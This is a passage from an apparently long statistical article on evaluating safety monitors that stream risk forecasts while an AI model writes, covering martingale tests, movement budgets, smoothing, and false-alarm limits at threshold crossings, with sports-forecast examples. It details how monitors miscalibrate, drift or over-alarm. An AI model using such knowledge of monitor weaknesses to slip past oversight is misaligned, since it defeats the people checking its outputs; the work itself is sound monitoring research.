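The true risks are unknown, but $r_i(1-r_i)$ can't exceed 1/4, so the standard error is at most the root-mean-square difference between the two forecasts divided by $\sqrt n$. In the earlier example, where monitor A gave 50 suspicious outputs a 3.6% risk and monitor B gave them 60%, this difference is 0.129. With 1,000 outputs, the margin of error (two standard errors) is at most about 0.008. The monitors' scores differ by 0.0167, about twice that margin, so B is clearly better.

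The bound makes the interval much too wide when the monitors disagree mainly about low-risk outputs. At a true risk of 0.63%, the interval is about six times too wide. Lai and colleagues suggest grouping outputs that should have similar risks and estimating $r_i(1-r_i)$ from the outcomes in each group. If the risks within a group differ, this makes the interval wider than necessary. Yeh and colleagues tried other ways of estimating the term and found that they changed the intervals little and worked poorly near the end of the game.

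An interval at each position doesn't show which monitor is better overall. To compare two sports forecasters over a whole game, Yeh and colleagues square the difference between the forecasters' scores at each moment and add up the squares, so an early advantage can't cancel a late disadvantage. They compare the total with the distribution expected if the forecasters were equally skilled. In simulated games, the test detected one forecaster's lack of information about team strength in 38% of trials with 100 games and 98% of trials with 500.

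Rare harm requires far more outputs than that. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares a forecast of 1 in 1,000 with one a third as large over 10,000 cases. Suppose ten events occur, as the higher forecast implies. A standard 95% interval for the true frequency then runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. That interval includes frequencies below 0.067%, where the lower forecast has the better expected Brier score, so even 10,000 cases can't show which forecast is better.

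#### Betting on the updates

Averages over time ignore the order of the forecasts. Beuoy describes two forecasters, Bob and Alice, who estimate the chance of a home win at the start of each quarter. Bob's forecasts are 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice's are 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. The home team wins, and both have an average Brier score of 0.145.

Beuoy has Alice and Bob bet against each other instead. Each starts with $50 and stakes the amount that maximizes the expected logarithm of their money, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. The price of the first bet is the average of their forecasts, 65%. When Bob lowers his forecast to 50%, his position is worth only $45. In the third quarter, Bob bets against the home team at about 66%, just before raising his forecast to 80%. He ends with about $41 and Alice with $59, because she reached each new forecast first.

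The betting method is good at detecting forecasts that fluctuate for no reason. In 10,000 simulated games, one model used the correct probabilities and another overreacted to the last ten points. The correct model won the betting in 96% of games but had the better average Brier score in only 80%. Betting was less successful against a steady error. When a team won 53% of points and the wrong model assumed 50%, betting identified the correct model in 76% of games and the Brier score did so in 81%. Carrying the money over from game to game helped, and after 50 games average scores were more accurate than betting in only 2 of 110 scenarios.

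Another advantage of betting for monitors is that hundreds of nearly identical forecasts hardly affect the result, because a small change in the forecast leads to a small bet. A serious weakness is that all bets between two forecasters are settled once they agree, so Alice would have won the same amount if the home team had lost. Betting would likewise rank two monitors that converge on the same wrong forecast by which one reached it first, so it can supplement a proper score but not replace it.

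#### Resampling whole prompts

All the forecasts for one output share its outcome. If 36 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and a monitor makes 100 forecasts for each output, the operator has 100,000 forecasts but still only 36 harmful outcomes. Treating the forecasts as independent could make the calculated margin of error ten times too small.

Outputs can also depend on each other. In Mishra and colleagues' data, seven models answered the same 6,000 prompts, and all 1,535 harmful answers came from 509 of those prompts. Eighteen prompts produced harmful answers from all seven models. The counts in their data imply that the standard error of the harm rate is at least 1.9 times what it would be if the answers were independent.

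The evaluator can compute confidence intervals with a *bootstrap* that resamples prompts. Each draw takes as many prompts as the test set contains, with replacement, and includes all the answers to each drawn prompt with their complete forecast paths. The evaluator recalculates the surface, the grid score or the difference between two monitors for each of a few thousand draws, and the spread of the results gives the interval. When comparing two monitors, the evaluator uses the same draws for both, so that they face the same mix of easy and hard prompts. For a band that covers a whole curve, the evaluator records the largest deviation across all positions in each draw, because checking many positions separately would turn up some false departures.

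Sometimes even the prompt is too small a unit to resample. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner resample teams instead of games because each team plays many games in a season. Similarly, if a test set contains 500 jailbreak prompts made from ten templates, the evaluator should resample the templates. The resulting interval will be wide because the set contains only ten independent kinds of attack.

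## Do successive forecasts change by the right amount?

Testing forecasts separately at each position doesn't compare each forecast with the one before it. Suppose a monitor gives some unfinished answers a 20% risk, and one sentence later its forecasts for the same answers average 30%. The 20% forecast was wrong when the monitor gave it, because anyone who knew this pattern could have forecast 30% immediately. Rises and falls have to cancel out on average, whatever the forecasts have been so far. A series with this property is called a *martingale*.

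The true risk of a prefix always has the property. It is an average over all continuations, and every continuation starts with some next token. The risk now is therefore the average of the risks one token later, weighted by the probabilities of those tokens:

$$r_k=E[r_{k+1}\mid x,\,y_{\le k}].$$

Rises and falls in the forecast don't have to be equally common. In an invented example, an answer has three paragraphs, each with a 10% chance of turning harmful if the text so far has been harmless. The risk is 27% at the start, 19% after one harmless paragraph, 10% after two and zero after all three. About 73% of such answers show this steady decline, and jumps to 100% in the rest balance it. A decline among harmless outputs is therefore not a fault, and an evaluator has to test harmful and harmless outputs together. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Sequential Decision Making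 Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* that the size of the next change can be predictable, but its direction can't.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, turn this idea into a definition of calibration for a whole forecast path. For a yes-or-no outcome, it requires that

$$f_k=P(Y=1\mid f_1,\dots,f_k)\quad\text{for every }k.$$

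They call this auto-calibration, and it is the same as *sequential calibration*. They prove that it is equivalent to each of these conditions:

- The forecasts form a martingale when the outcome, 0 or 1, follows as the last term.
- The forecasts form a martingale, and the last forecast is calibrated given the whole path.
- Each forecast is the correct risk given some body of information, and that information never shrinks.

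The third condition is the most useful for thinking about monitors. A monitor can ignore most of the text and still be sequentially calibrated, as with a constant forecast at the base rate. But if it uses a piece of evidence in one forecast, it must also use that evidence in every later forecast.

### Right at every position, wrong along the path

Suppose a monitor saves compute by reading only the latest window of text. Each output has two windows, and each window either looks suspicious or doesn't. The numbers are invented, and the usual 36 in 1,000 outputs are harmful.

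| Suspicious windows | Outputs | Harmful | True risk | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 24 | 60% | 27% | 27% |
| First only | 60 | 3 | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Second only | 60 | 3 | 5% | 1% | 27% |
| Neither | 840 | 6 | 0.7% | 1% | 1% |

At each position, 100 outputs get a forecast of 27%, and 27 of them are harmful. The other 900 get 1%, and 9 of them are harmful. Both reliability diagrams are therefore perfect. But the second forecast averages 11.4% after a first forecast of 27%, and 2.7% after a first forecast of 1%, so the average change is predictable from the first forecast. The second forecast is also miscalibrated once the first is taken into account, because outputs that went from 27% to 1% have a risk of 5%. A monitor that used both windows would have a Brier score of 0.0213 at the second position, compared with 0.0286 for the window monitor.

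The general point comes from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), which describes a person who bases each forecast only on the most recent signal. This person is calibrated at every distance from the outcome, but keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain.

Keeping the highest forecast so far to prevent forgetting makes even a sequentially calibrated monitor miscalibrated. With both windows in use, the forecast for the 60 outputs in the table's second row falls from 27% to 5%, but the highest forecast stays at 27% although only 5% of them are harmful. Over all 1,000 outputs, the highest forecasts imply about 52 harmful ones instead of 36. This happens because a running maximum can never fall to offset its rises. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner describe the peak of a path as a selected extreme, since nobody can tell when a forecast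 appears whether a later one will be higher. The forecast at the first crossing of a fixed threshold is different because a monitor can recognize that crossing without looking ahead.

### Testing the updates

In 1987 William Nordhaus proposed testing forecasts by their revisions, the differences between successive forecasts, which should average zero and be uncorrelated with each other. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, add a plot and a regression. A plot of later forecasts against earlier ones, across many generations, should cluster around the diagonal. A regression of the latest change on any forecasts made before it should have coefficients of zero. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the slope from regressing the change on only the preceding forecast. For the window monitor that slope is −0.67, so on average two thirds of the difference between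 a high and a low forecast disappears by the next update.

Foster and Stine developed their method for forecasts of quantities, such as demand for a product. From each forecast they extract the probability that the quantity will fall below a fixed threshold, and these probabilities must form a martingale. This *threshold martingale* suits judges that give a score instead of a verdict. An evaluator can check the forecast probabilities that the final score will exceed 0.5, along with those for other cutoffs.

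Wilkinson and Ferro object that one can inspect Nordhaus's conditions but can't test them exactly without further assumptions about the revisions. Their test replaces the unknown outcome with a random draw. If the monitor's next forecast is 30%, they draw "harmful" with a probability of 30% and check whether such draws are as frequent as the present forecast implies. To put all forecasts on one scale, they use the *probability integral transform*. For a yes-or-no outcome and a present forecast of $f$, it turns a harmless draw into a random number between 0 and $1-f$, and a harmful draw into one between $1-f$ and 1. At the last forecast, the real outcome replaces the draw. Under sequential calibration, all these numbers are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, which standard tests can check.

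The method adds most when the outcome is a quantity. In one of Wilkinson and Ferro's examples, a forecaster's average prediction is always right but the spread around it is twice what it should be. Nordhaus's revisions look perfect, but the synthetic values reveal the error. For a yes-or-no outcome, the probability of harm also determines the spread, so the only gain is that the test is exact. The random draws reduce the test's power. For the window monitor, about 2.5% of the synthetic values from the second update would fall in the top 1% of the scale, and the rest would be spread almost evenly. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard choice, would usually miss this with 1,000 outputs, though the regression slope makes the fault obvious. Wilkinson and Ferro suggest also testing whether the values are independent of earlier forecasts, which would help.

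These tests need a judge only for the step from the last forecast to the outcome. An operator can therefore run the other steps on unlabelled traffic, and a failure there rules out sequential calibration for any outcome. A pass is much weaker evidence. Wilkinson and Ferro note that good forecasts of one event would probably still pass if tested against an unrelated event, because only the last value would change. A monitor that passes still needs a reliability diagram based on real outcomes. Wilkinson and Ferro also construct a faulty series in which neighbouring forecasts look consistent and the fault appears only when one skips the middle forecast, so the test is worth repeating using only every second or every tenth forecast.

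### A budget for movement

Augenblick and Rabin derive a test that also gives the size of the problem. They measure movement by the squared change in the forecast, and uncertainty by $f(1-f)$, which is zero at 0% and 100% and largest at 50%. Expanding the squares gives

$$(f_{k+1}-f_k)^2-\big[f_k(1-f_k)-f_{k+1}(1-f_{k+1})\big]=(2f_k-1)(f_k-f_{k+1}).$$

Once the path up to $f_k$ is known, $2f_k-1$ is a fixed number. For a martingale, $f_k-f_{k+1}$ averages zero, so the right-hand side does too. Each step's expected squared movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Adding up all the steps, with the outcome as the last term, gives

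$$E\Big[\sum_k(f_{k+1}-f_k)^2\Big]=f_0(1-f_0).$$

If a monitor starts every output at the base rate of 3.6%, the squared changes in its forecast should add up to no more than $0.036\times0.964=0.0347$ per output on average. This limit is highest for a starting forecast of 50%, where it is 0.25. It doesn't depend on the number of updates, so it is the same for a monitor that reports after every token as for one that reports three times.

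The last term of the sum is the final forecast's Brier score, the squared difference between that forecast and the outcome. The more a calibrated monitor's forecasts move before the end, the lower its final Brier score, by the same amount on average. Foster and Stine use the running total to see when information arrives. At any position, the movement so far plus the remaining uncertainty $f_k(1-f_k)$ should average the initial uncertainty, and the running total rises steeply over the part of the text that tends to decide the outcome.

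The window monitor's forecasts change too much. The mean squared change is 0.0061 from the base rate to the first forecast, 0.0081 at the second update and 0.0286 from the last forecast to the outcome. These add up to 0.0428, which is 23% more than expected from a calibrated monitor. The excess equals the contribution of the second update, which moves 120 forecasts by 26 percentage points each but leaves the average uncertainty unchanged.

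An evaluator runs the test by adding up $(2f_k-1)(f_k-f_{k+1})$ along each path, averaging over outputs, and resampling prompts to get a margin of error. Outputs that finish early have to stay in the sample with their outcome as the last value. Otherwise the base rate rises as harmless outputs drop out, and even perfect forecasts would seem to rise predictably.

As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin apply the usual normal approximation only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. At a base rate of 3.6%, reaching that total takes about 87 outputs, of which only three would be harmful. In their simulations, the approximation still failed in some cases where forecasts near 0 or 1 made large one-sided moves. Forecasts of rare harm move this way, so 87 outputs is a minimum.

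### Probe readings that move by 0.26 per token

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) uses probes at every token of a model's reasoning to predict its final answer. When a probe used only the latest token's activations, its output changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next.

An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the mean squared move was at least $0.26^2\approx0.068$. At that rate, these readings would exhaust the largest possible budget, 0.25, in under four tokens ($0.25/0.068\approx3.7$). Over a chain of 500 tokens, their total would be at least 130 times that budget. At a base rate of 3.6%, the square of a single average move would be about twice the whole budget. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report only the average move, and the comparison with the budget is a new calculation from that number. The comparison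 requires no outcome labels and holds for any base rate and any judge.

The raw readings therefore can't be sequentially calibrated risks. They could still contain useful information about the outcome, and the calculation doesn't show why they move. One possible cause is noise. Augenblick and Rabin show that independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$ add $2\sigma^2$ to the expected squared movement at each step. Errors with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points would produce a mean squared move of 0.068 even if the true risk never changed. The readings may also respond to the content of single tokens, much as the window monitor responds to single windows. Activations at the latest token can carry information about earlier text, but a probe may not use it consistently.

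Rescaling the readings is a poor remedy. To keep 500 updates within a budget of 0.25, the typical move would have to shrink to about two percentage points. The forecasts would then be nearly constant, and their moves would still tend to reverse.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues get much steadier forecasts by combining activations from all the tokens so far. One version averages the activations. Another computes the forecast from the highest value each internal feature has reached. Unlike the highest forecast so far, this forecast can still fall, because a high value of some features can lower it. The researchers describe the result as stable, but an evaluator would have to compare the forecasts' total movement with the fall in uncertainty to tell whether the forecasts change by the right amount.

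### What too much and too little movement indicate

The term $(2f_k-1)(f_k-f_{k+1})$ is positive on average when forecasts tend to drift towards 50%, and negative when they tend to drift away from it. Most forecasts of rare harm are far below 50%, so too much movement usually means that low forecasts tend to rise later, and too little means that they tend to fall. If the base rate is 3.6%, a monitor that gives every output a 1% risk has 3.6 times as much movement as it should, all in the final step from forecast to outcome. A monitor that gives every output a 10% risk has less than half as much as it should. Comparing the average forecast with the base rate first rules out these simple errors.

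The way a forecaster handles evidence can also cause too much or too little movement. In Augenblick and Rabin's models, people change their beliefs too much when they exaggerate new evidence or neglect what they already knew, and too little when they discount new evidence or cling to their first impression. A monitor that moves too much might raise its forecast sharply at the word "explosive" in a history lesson. One that moves too little might keep its forecast low because the answer opened with a warning, even after the answer has begun to give instructions.

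Real forecasters usually come closer to the right amount of movement than the probe readings do. Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasts of geopolitical events by 3,408 volunteers moved 20% too much, and prices in a sports betting market moved about 5% too much. Forecasts from the baseball website Fangraphs, which estimates each team's chance of winning from past games in similar situations, moved 7% too little. These forecasts are calibrated, but they can drop information, such as how the score changed earlier in the game, when the situation changes.

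An overall figure can hide errors that cancel. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) finds that people make both of the errors named in its title, and it tests for them by sorting updates by the strength of the evidence. The sorting has to use something known before the update, so an evaluator of a monitor could sort by position, current forecast or type of prompt. The test also can't detect errors in updates that start from exactly 50%, because $2f_k-1$ is then zero.

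Running more than one test is worthwhile. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin with 100 paths, the movement test detected moderate overreaction 62% of the time, compared with 14% for a test of correlation between successive changes. When the only fault was a wrong starting forecast (60% instead of 50%), the movement test detected it in 6% of trials, barely more than its false-alarm rate, while a simple check for overall drift detected it in 52%.

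#### Monitors that are language models

Some monitors are language models that read a prefix and state a probability, and the evidence on how such models revise their beliefs is mixed. *Martingale Score* found that models' updates during reasoning tended to reinforce their initial views (entrenchment). By contrast, Akke and colleagues had five leading models choose chemistry and biology experiments and learn the results, and found that the models overreacted to new data in every setting, most of all at the first step. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also reports instability in early steps, for a model that wrote a series of thoughts and answers to math and science questions. It infers this from how similar the texts' representations were, which is less direct than testing probabilities. The last two results are a reason to test early updates separately.

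Akke and colleagues also correct a bias in the regression test. If stated probabilities contain random error, an unusually high one is probably too high, and the next will tend to be lower. This makes the slope negative, so even a perfectly rational forecaster appears to overreact. Akke and colleagues still found overreaction after removing this bias. The bias can't explain the entrenchment in *Martingale Score*, because entrenchment makes the slope positive.

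For a monitor, the correction is appropriate only if the error comes from the measurement, for instance when a second model infers the monitor's belief from its reasoning. If the random error is in the number the operator receives and acts on, it is the monitor's fault and the test should count it. Asking the monitor several times about the same prefix shows how large that error is.

### When smoothing helps and when it hides news

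Smoothing helps when the movement it removes comes from noise or inconsistent weighting. Foster and Stine tested two simple models of basketball games, with a forecast every 15 seconds. They labelled the teams at random, so every path started at 50% with a budget of 0.25. The first model gave a five-point lead the same weight in the first quarter as in the last ten seconds, and its total movement was 0.437. The second accounted for the time left, and its total was 0.377. They then applied what they call a *martingale filter* to the second model. The filter splits each forecast into the contributions of successive pieces of news, estimates how the weight of each piece varies in later forecasts, and replaces these weights with their average, so that each piece keeps the same weight for the rest of the game.

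| Model, 1,161 test games | Mean squared error | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the time left | 0.1649 | 0.437 |
| Uses the time left | 0.1598 | 0.377 |
| Uses the time left, filtered | 0.1589 | 0.253 |

The filter brought the movement close to its target and slightly reduced the error. Foster and Stine prove that the filter can't increase the expected error, but they have no such proof for the movement. The filter can occasionally give forecasts below 0 or above 1, which an operator would have to cut off at those limits.

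Smoothing does harm when a change in the forecast reflects new information. Wilkinson and Ferro analyse a forecaster who knows the best forecast but, reluctant to change too much, moves only halfway towards it from the previous one. Suppose an answer reaches its first working instruction and the true risk rises from 5% to 65% and stays there. The smoothed forecasts are 35%, 50%, 57.5% and 61%. Each rise is predictable from the one before, and an operator who stops outputs at 60% acts three updates late. Averaging over all the text so far has a similar effect late in a long output. After 1,000 tokens, each new token counts for about a thousandth of the average, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that their averaged readings became increasingly unresponsive.

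The correlation between successive changes in the forecast helps to distinguish a monitor that is too slow from one that is noisy or overreacts. If rises tend to follow rises, the monitor is too slow, and more smoothing will make it worse. If falls tend to follow rises, it has the opposite problem, and smoothing may help. The smoothed forecasts should also have a better proper score than the originals on held-out data, since a constant forecast has no noise but isn't useful.

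Smoothing usually has to come before recalibration. Averaging the window monitor's two forecasts gives 27% when both windows are suspicious, 14% when one is and 1% when neither is, but the true risks are 60%, 5% and 0.7%. The average sorts outputs into the same three groups as a monitor with full memory would, so recalibrating it at the second position would correct the percentages. Recalibrating the original forecasts first would not help, because they were already calibrated at each position.

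### Why the target has to stay fixed

Foster and Stine stress that in a martingale of forecasts, the information changes but the target stays fixed. Of the four possible targets for a monitor, only eventual harm stays fixed. A perfect detector of harm already in the text, for example, fails every test in this section even though it identifies its own target without error. It starts at 0 for every output, so its budget is zero, but it jumps to 1 in the 36 outputs that turn harmful. Its average movement is therefore 0.036, and its readings can only rise.

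Forecasts with a moving deadline fail for a similar reason. If the question is always whether harm will begin within the next 20 sentences, each update adds a sentence at the end of the period and drops one from the start. The forecast can then change predictably even when nothing surprising has happened. The rollouts behind ProbGuard have a mild version of this problem because they stop 512 tokens after each prefix, so the deadline moves with the prefix. The effect is probably negligible as the prefix grows from 5 to 20 tokens, but it might not be over a long answer. A test of such a monitor needs a fixed end point, such as the 512th token of the answer.

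Even with a fixed target, forecasts can drift if the monitor learned to estimate risk from a different model's outputs. If the current model refuses more often than that one, the forecasts will start too high and predictably fall as refusals appear. An operator who finds such a drift after changing the model or its sampling temperature should re-estimate the risks before concluding that the monitor updates its forecasts incorrectly.

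## How reliable is the forecast at the moment it triggers an alarm?

An operator who stops an output when its risk forecast first reaches 50% acts only on that forecast. Forecasts that trigger alarms are selected for being the first to reach the threshold, so a monitor can be calibrated at every preset position and still overestimate the risk when it raises an alarm.

The window monitor from the previous section, which forecast 27% for suspicious windows and 1% for the rest, overstates the risk when it triggers an alarm. Suppose each output triggers an alarm the first time its forecast is 27%. At the first position, 100 outputs trigger an alarm, and 27 of them are harmful. At the second position, another 60 outputs trigger an alarm because only their second window looks suspicious, and 3 of them are harmful. So 30 of the 160 alarms (19%) are for harmful outputs, although the forecast was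 27% every time. The 27% forecast looked calibrated at the second position because it also covered 40 outputs, 24 of them harmful, that had already triggered an alarm.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) warn in *E-valuator* that calibrated scores don't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate, and that checking after every step makes the problem worse. Here, as in Schirmer and colleagues, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that ever trigger an alarm. For the window monitor it is 130 out of 964, or 13.5%, although only 7.6% of harmless outputs have a high forecast at either position considered alone.

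Sequential calibration rules this fault out, because the path so far shows whether the forecast has just crossed the threshold for the first time.

### How many harmless outputs should reach a threshold

A betting argument gives the number of outputs whose forecasts reach $x$. Imagine a contract on each output that always costs the current forecast in dollars and pays \$1 if the output turns out harmful. By the *optional stopping theorem*, if the forecasts are a martingale, no buying rule can make or lose money on average, as long as it doesn't depend on future forecasts. Suppose that forecasts start below $x$ and move without jumps, and that someone buys a contract on each output when its forecast first reaches $x$. Every harmful output's forecast must pass $x$ on its way to 1, so with 36 harmful outputs in 1,000, the buyer collects \$36. The contracts must therefore also cost \$36 on average,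 which at $x$ dollars each means $36/x$ contracts.

For a single output with a starting forecast of $p_0$, the chance of ever reaching $x$ is therefore $p_0/x$. A share $1-x$ of the outputs that reach it end harmlessly. Dividing by the share of all outputs that are harmless gives the false-alarm rate:

$$P(\text{forecast reaches }x\mid\text{harmless})=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{1-x}{x}.$$

| Threshold | Outputs in 1,000 that reach it | Harmless ones among them | Share of all harmless outputs |
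|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 | 324 | 33.6% |
| 27% | 133 | 97 | 10.1% |
| 50% | 72 | 36 | 3.7% |
| 90% | 40 | 4 | 0.4% |

The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds. A rise in the forecast from 3.6% to 50% multiplies the odds of harm by about 27, and one in 27 harmless outputs reaches 50%. A rise from 3.6% to 90% multiplies the odds by 241, and one in 241 harmless outputs reaches 90%.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner derive this formula for sports forecasts. It is a special case of an older result in probability theory, which Nikeghbali and Yor (2006) state in *Doob's maximal identity, multiplicative decompositions and enlargements of filtrations*. The betting argument comes from *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous, 2013), which applies it to elections. Exactly one candidate wins, so on average $1/x$ candidates should reach a market price of at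 least $x$. In the 2012 contest for the Republican presidential nomination, three candidates reached a price of $1/3$ and five reached $1/5$, exactly the expected numbers, although commentators thought that unusually many candidates had risen and fallen. Nine reached $1/6$, where the expected number was six.

#### When forecasts jump

A monitor's forecast can jump because a single sentence can reveal a lot. If it jumps from 30% to 80%, the buyer pays 80 cents for a contract instead of the 50 cents set by the rule. The same \$36 then buys fewer contracts, so fewer outputs can cross the threshold. *Information on trajectories* (2026) likewise attributes the shortfall for martingales in general to the average overshoot. Some harmful outputs may also end before they reach the threshold. For both reasons, the formula gives only an upper limit.

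Pipping-Gamón and Wyner give exact corrections for the two effects. Their result can be rewritten using two numbers that any evaluation can report, the monitor's power $w$ (the share of harmful outputs that trigger an alarm) and the mean forecast $\bar f$ at the moment of the alarm:

$$\text{false-alarm rate}=w\cdot\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{1-\bar f}{\bar f}.$$

Suppose a monitor with a 50% threshold catches 80% of harmful outputs, and its forecasts average 60% when they trigger an alarm. If it is sequentially calibrated, its false-alarm rate must be about 2.0%, below the limit of 3.7%.

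The window monitor's false-alarm rate of 13.5% exceeds the limit of 10.1% for its threshold of 27%. A monitor that retained both windows would trigger alarms for 100 outputs, 73 of them harmless, all at the first position. Its false-alarm rate would be 7.6%, as the corrected formula gives for a power of 75%.

The argument also works for falling forecasts. At most about one of the 36 harmful outputs should ever get a forecast as low as 0.1%, and at most ten should get one as low as 1%. An operator who wants to stop monitoring outputs that look safe, to save compute, can use these limits to check whether the low forecasts are reliable.

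#### Prompts with different starting risks

Each output contributes at most $p_0(1-x)/x$ expected false alarms. This limit is proportional to $p_0$, so one can add up the limits for different prompts. If 900 prompts start at a risk of 1% and 100 start at 27%, their risks add up to 36. At a threshold of 50%, the limit is therefore also 36 false alarms, or 3.7% of the 964 expected harmless outputs. A plain average of the limits on each prompt's false-alarm rate would be 4.6%, which is too high because the riskier prompts produce fewer harmless outputs and should count for less.

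Prompts that start above the threshold need to be counted separately. With a threshold of 20%, the 100 riskier prompts would trigger alarms before the model wrote anything, and 73 of these alarms would be false. The other 900 prompts could add up to 36 false alarms, for a total of at most 109. The simple formula gives a limit of 144, which is still valid but loose.

#### What an excess means

If more harmless outputs cross the threshold than the limit allows, and chance can't explain the difference, then the forecasts are not sequentially calibrated. Suppose 60 harmless outputs reach 50%. Even if all 36 harmful ones do too, only 37.5% of the alarms are for harmful outputs, although each forecast was at least 50%. Staying within the limit is weaker evidence of calibration, because the limit counts every harmful output, including those the monitor misses. A monitor that reaches 50% on 30 harmless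 and 18 harmful outputs is within the limit of 36, but again only 37.5% of its alarms are for harmful outputs.

The limit is best based on the observed number of harmful outputs, because a limit based on the monitor's own starting forecasts can be misleading if those forecasts are too low. For example, a monitor that started every output at 1% could exceed that limit even if all its later forecasts were correct.

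Frequent checking can produce very high false-alarm rates. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran guard models after each sentence and counted a false positive if a guard flagged any prefix of a safe response. On StreamSafe, their benchmark of responses with chains of thought, WildGuard and the version of Qwen3Guard built for full responses had F1 scores of about 95% when they read the full response. When they read it sentence by sentence, each flagged about 45% of the safe responses at some point. If they flagged safe outputs at that rate where 3.6% of all outputs are harmful, at most 8% of their flags would be for harmful outputs, so an operator couldn't interpret a flag as a risk of 50% or more. But on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, a calibrated monitor with a 50% threshold could flag up to 100% of the harmless ones, so a false-alarm rate of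 45% would not be evidence of miscalibration. Using false-alarm rates to test calibration therefore requires a realistic base rate.

### Blown leads in football and basketball

The largest application of the benchmark is to sports. In November 2019 the Chicago Bulls lost to the Los Angeles Lakers after leading by 18 points, when ESPN put their chance of winning at 96.9%. That was the Bulls' highest forecast of the game, and people examined the forecasts because the Bulls had lost, so the loss shouldn't be treated as an event with a 3% chance. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner therefore calculate how high the losing team's peak forecast should be when forecasts are calibrated.

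Either team can be the one that loses after reaching $x$. For a team that starts with a chance $p_0$ of winning, the probability of this is $p_0(1-x)/x$, and for its opponent it is $(1-p_0)(1-x)/x$. The starting chances cancel in the sum:

$$P(\text{loser's peak}\ge x)=\frac{1-x}{x}.$$

This holds when $x$ is at least the favourite's starting chance of winning. So if the favourite starts at 90% or below, then in one game in nine the eventual loser should at some point have had a 90% chance of winning.

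Pipping-Gamón and Wyner score each losing team's peak forecast from 0 to 1. The score is the share of games with the same starting forecast in which a calibrated path would have a lower peak. The Bulls game scores 0.968. If forecasts are continuous and calibrated, the scores are evenly spread, so 5% of games should score above 0.95, which usually corresponds to a peak above about 95.2%. Scores can only fall when forecasts jump or the published feed omits part of the path, so too many high scores are a sign of miscalibration, but too few are not.

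The test was applied to ESPN's published forecasts for regular-season games from 2018 to 2024. The data covered 1,848 National Football League (NFL) games, with a median of 175 updates per game, and 8,276 National Basketball Association (NBA) games, with a median of 466.

The NFL games showed no detectable departure from the benchmark ($p=0.736$), with 4.5% scoring above 0.95. The NBA games had too many extreme peaks ($p<0.001$), with 6.3% scoring above 0.95, an excess of 1.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3). The excess was larger at the 0.90 threshold, where 12.7% of games scored higher instead of the expected 10%. The result hardly changed after leaving out any one season or removing 16 games in which the feed had given the eventual loser a 100% chance of winning.

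#### Testing the first crossing directly

The loser's peak helps judge a famous collapse, but nobody can act on it because it is known only after the game. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner also examined the first time a team's forecast reached a threshold with time still on the clock. They compared the forecast's implied chance of losing at that moment with the share of teams that went on to lose.

| League | Threshold | First crossings | Implied losses | Actual losses | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
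|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL | 90% | 1,974 | 7.6% | 8.5% | 0.9 (−0.9 to 2.8) |
| NFL | 95% | 1,842 | 3.3% | 4.6% | 1.3 (−0.2 to 2.9) |
| NFL | 99% | 1,705 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.1 (0.2 to 2.2) |
| NBA | 90% | 9,371 | 8.8% | 12.5% | 3.7 (2.7 to 4.7) |
| NBA | 95% | 8,663 | 4.2% | 6.5% | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
| NBA | 99% | 7,660 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) |

When an NBA team's forecast chance of winning first reached 95%, the forecast averaged 95.8%, but such teams won only 93.5% of the time. They lost about one and a half times as often as forecast. The NFL forecasts also seem overconfident, though the evidence is clear only at the 99% threshold, where teams lost about three times as often as forecast.

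Jumps in the forecast don't affect this test because it uses the forecast's actual value when it crosses the threshold, rather than the threshold itself. NFL forecasts averaged 96.7% when they first reached 95%, overshooting by about twice as much as NBA forecasts. Overshooting makes the peak test lenient, which may be one reason it found nothing in the NFL.

#### Why checks at fixed times found so little

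Pipping-Gamón and Wyner also drew calibration surfaces for both leagues. They found a clear calibration error in 2 of 196 combinations of game time and forecast range for the NBA, and in 8 of 197 for the NFL. The NBA forecasts looked better by this measure, but only they failed the peak test.

The few errors at fixed times were also in the opposite direction from those at first crossings, where the forecasts were too confident. Almost all of them occurred late in games, when teams with forecasts just below 100% always won and teams with forecasts just above 0% always lost, so the forecasts were slightly too cautious.

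Both can be true of the same feed. At any given moment, some of the teams above 95% have just crossed it and others have been there for a long time. If forecasts overreact to recent events, they will be too high for the teams that have just crossed. They may be too low for the others, since a long spell above 95% is evidence that the lead is real. A check at a fixed time averages the two groups, whereas a first-crossing test includes only teams that have just crossed. The window monitor is an extreme case. At its second position, the risk is 5% for outputs that have just reached 27% and 60% for those that were already there.

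Pipping-Gamón and Wyner note that the model, its inputs, the nature of the game and the way ESPN publishes its forecasts could all contribute to the NBA result, and they don't establish that overreaction caused it. Statistical power also matters, because a fixed-time check divides the games among many small groups and has to allow for chance errors in all of them, while the first-crossing test puts thousands of cases into one comparison.

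### Testing a monitor's alarms

The first-crossing test transfers directly to safety monitors. The evaluator lets every test output run to its end and chooses candidate thresholds, for example 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%. For each threshold, the evaluator finds the first forecast in each path that reaches it and records that forecast $f_i$ and the outcome label $y_i$. Outputs that never reach the threshold drop out. With $m$ outputs left, the quantity to report is

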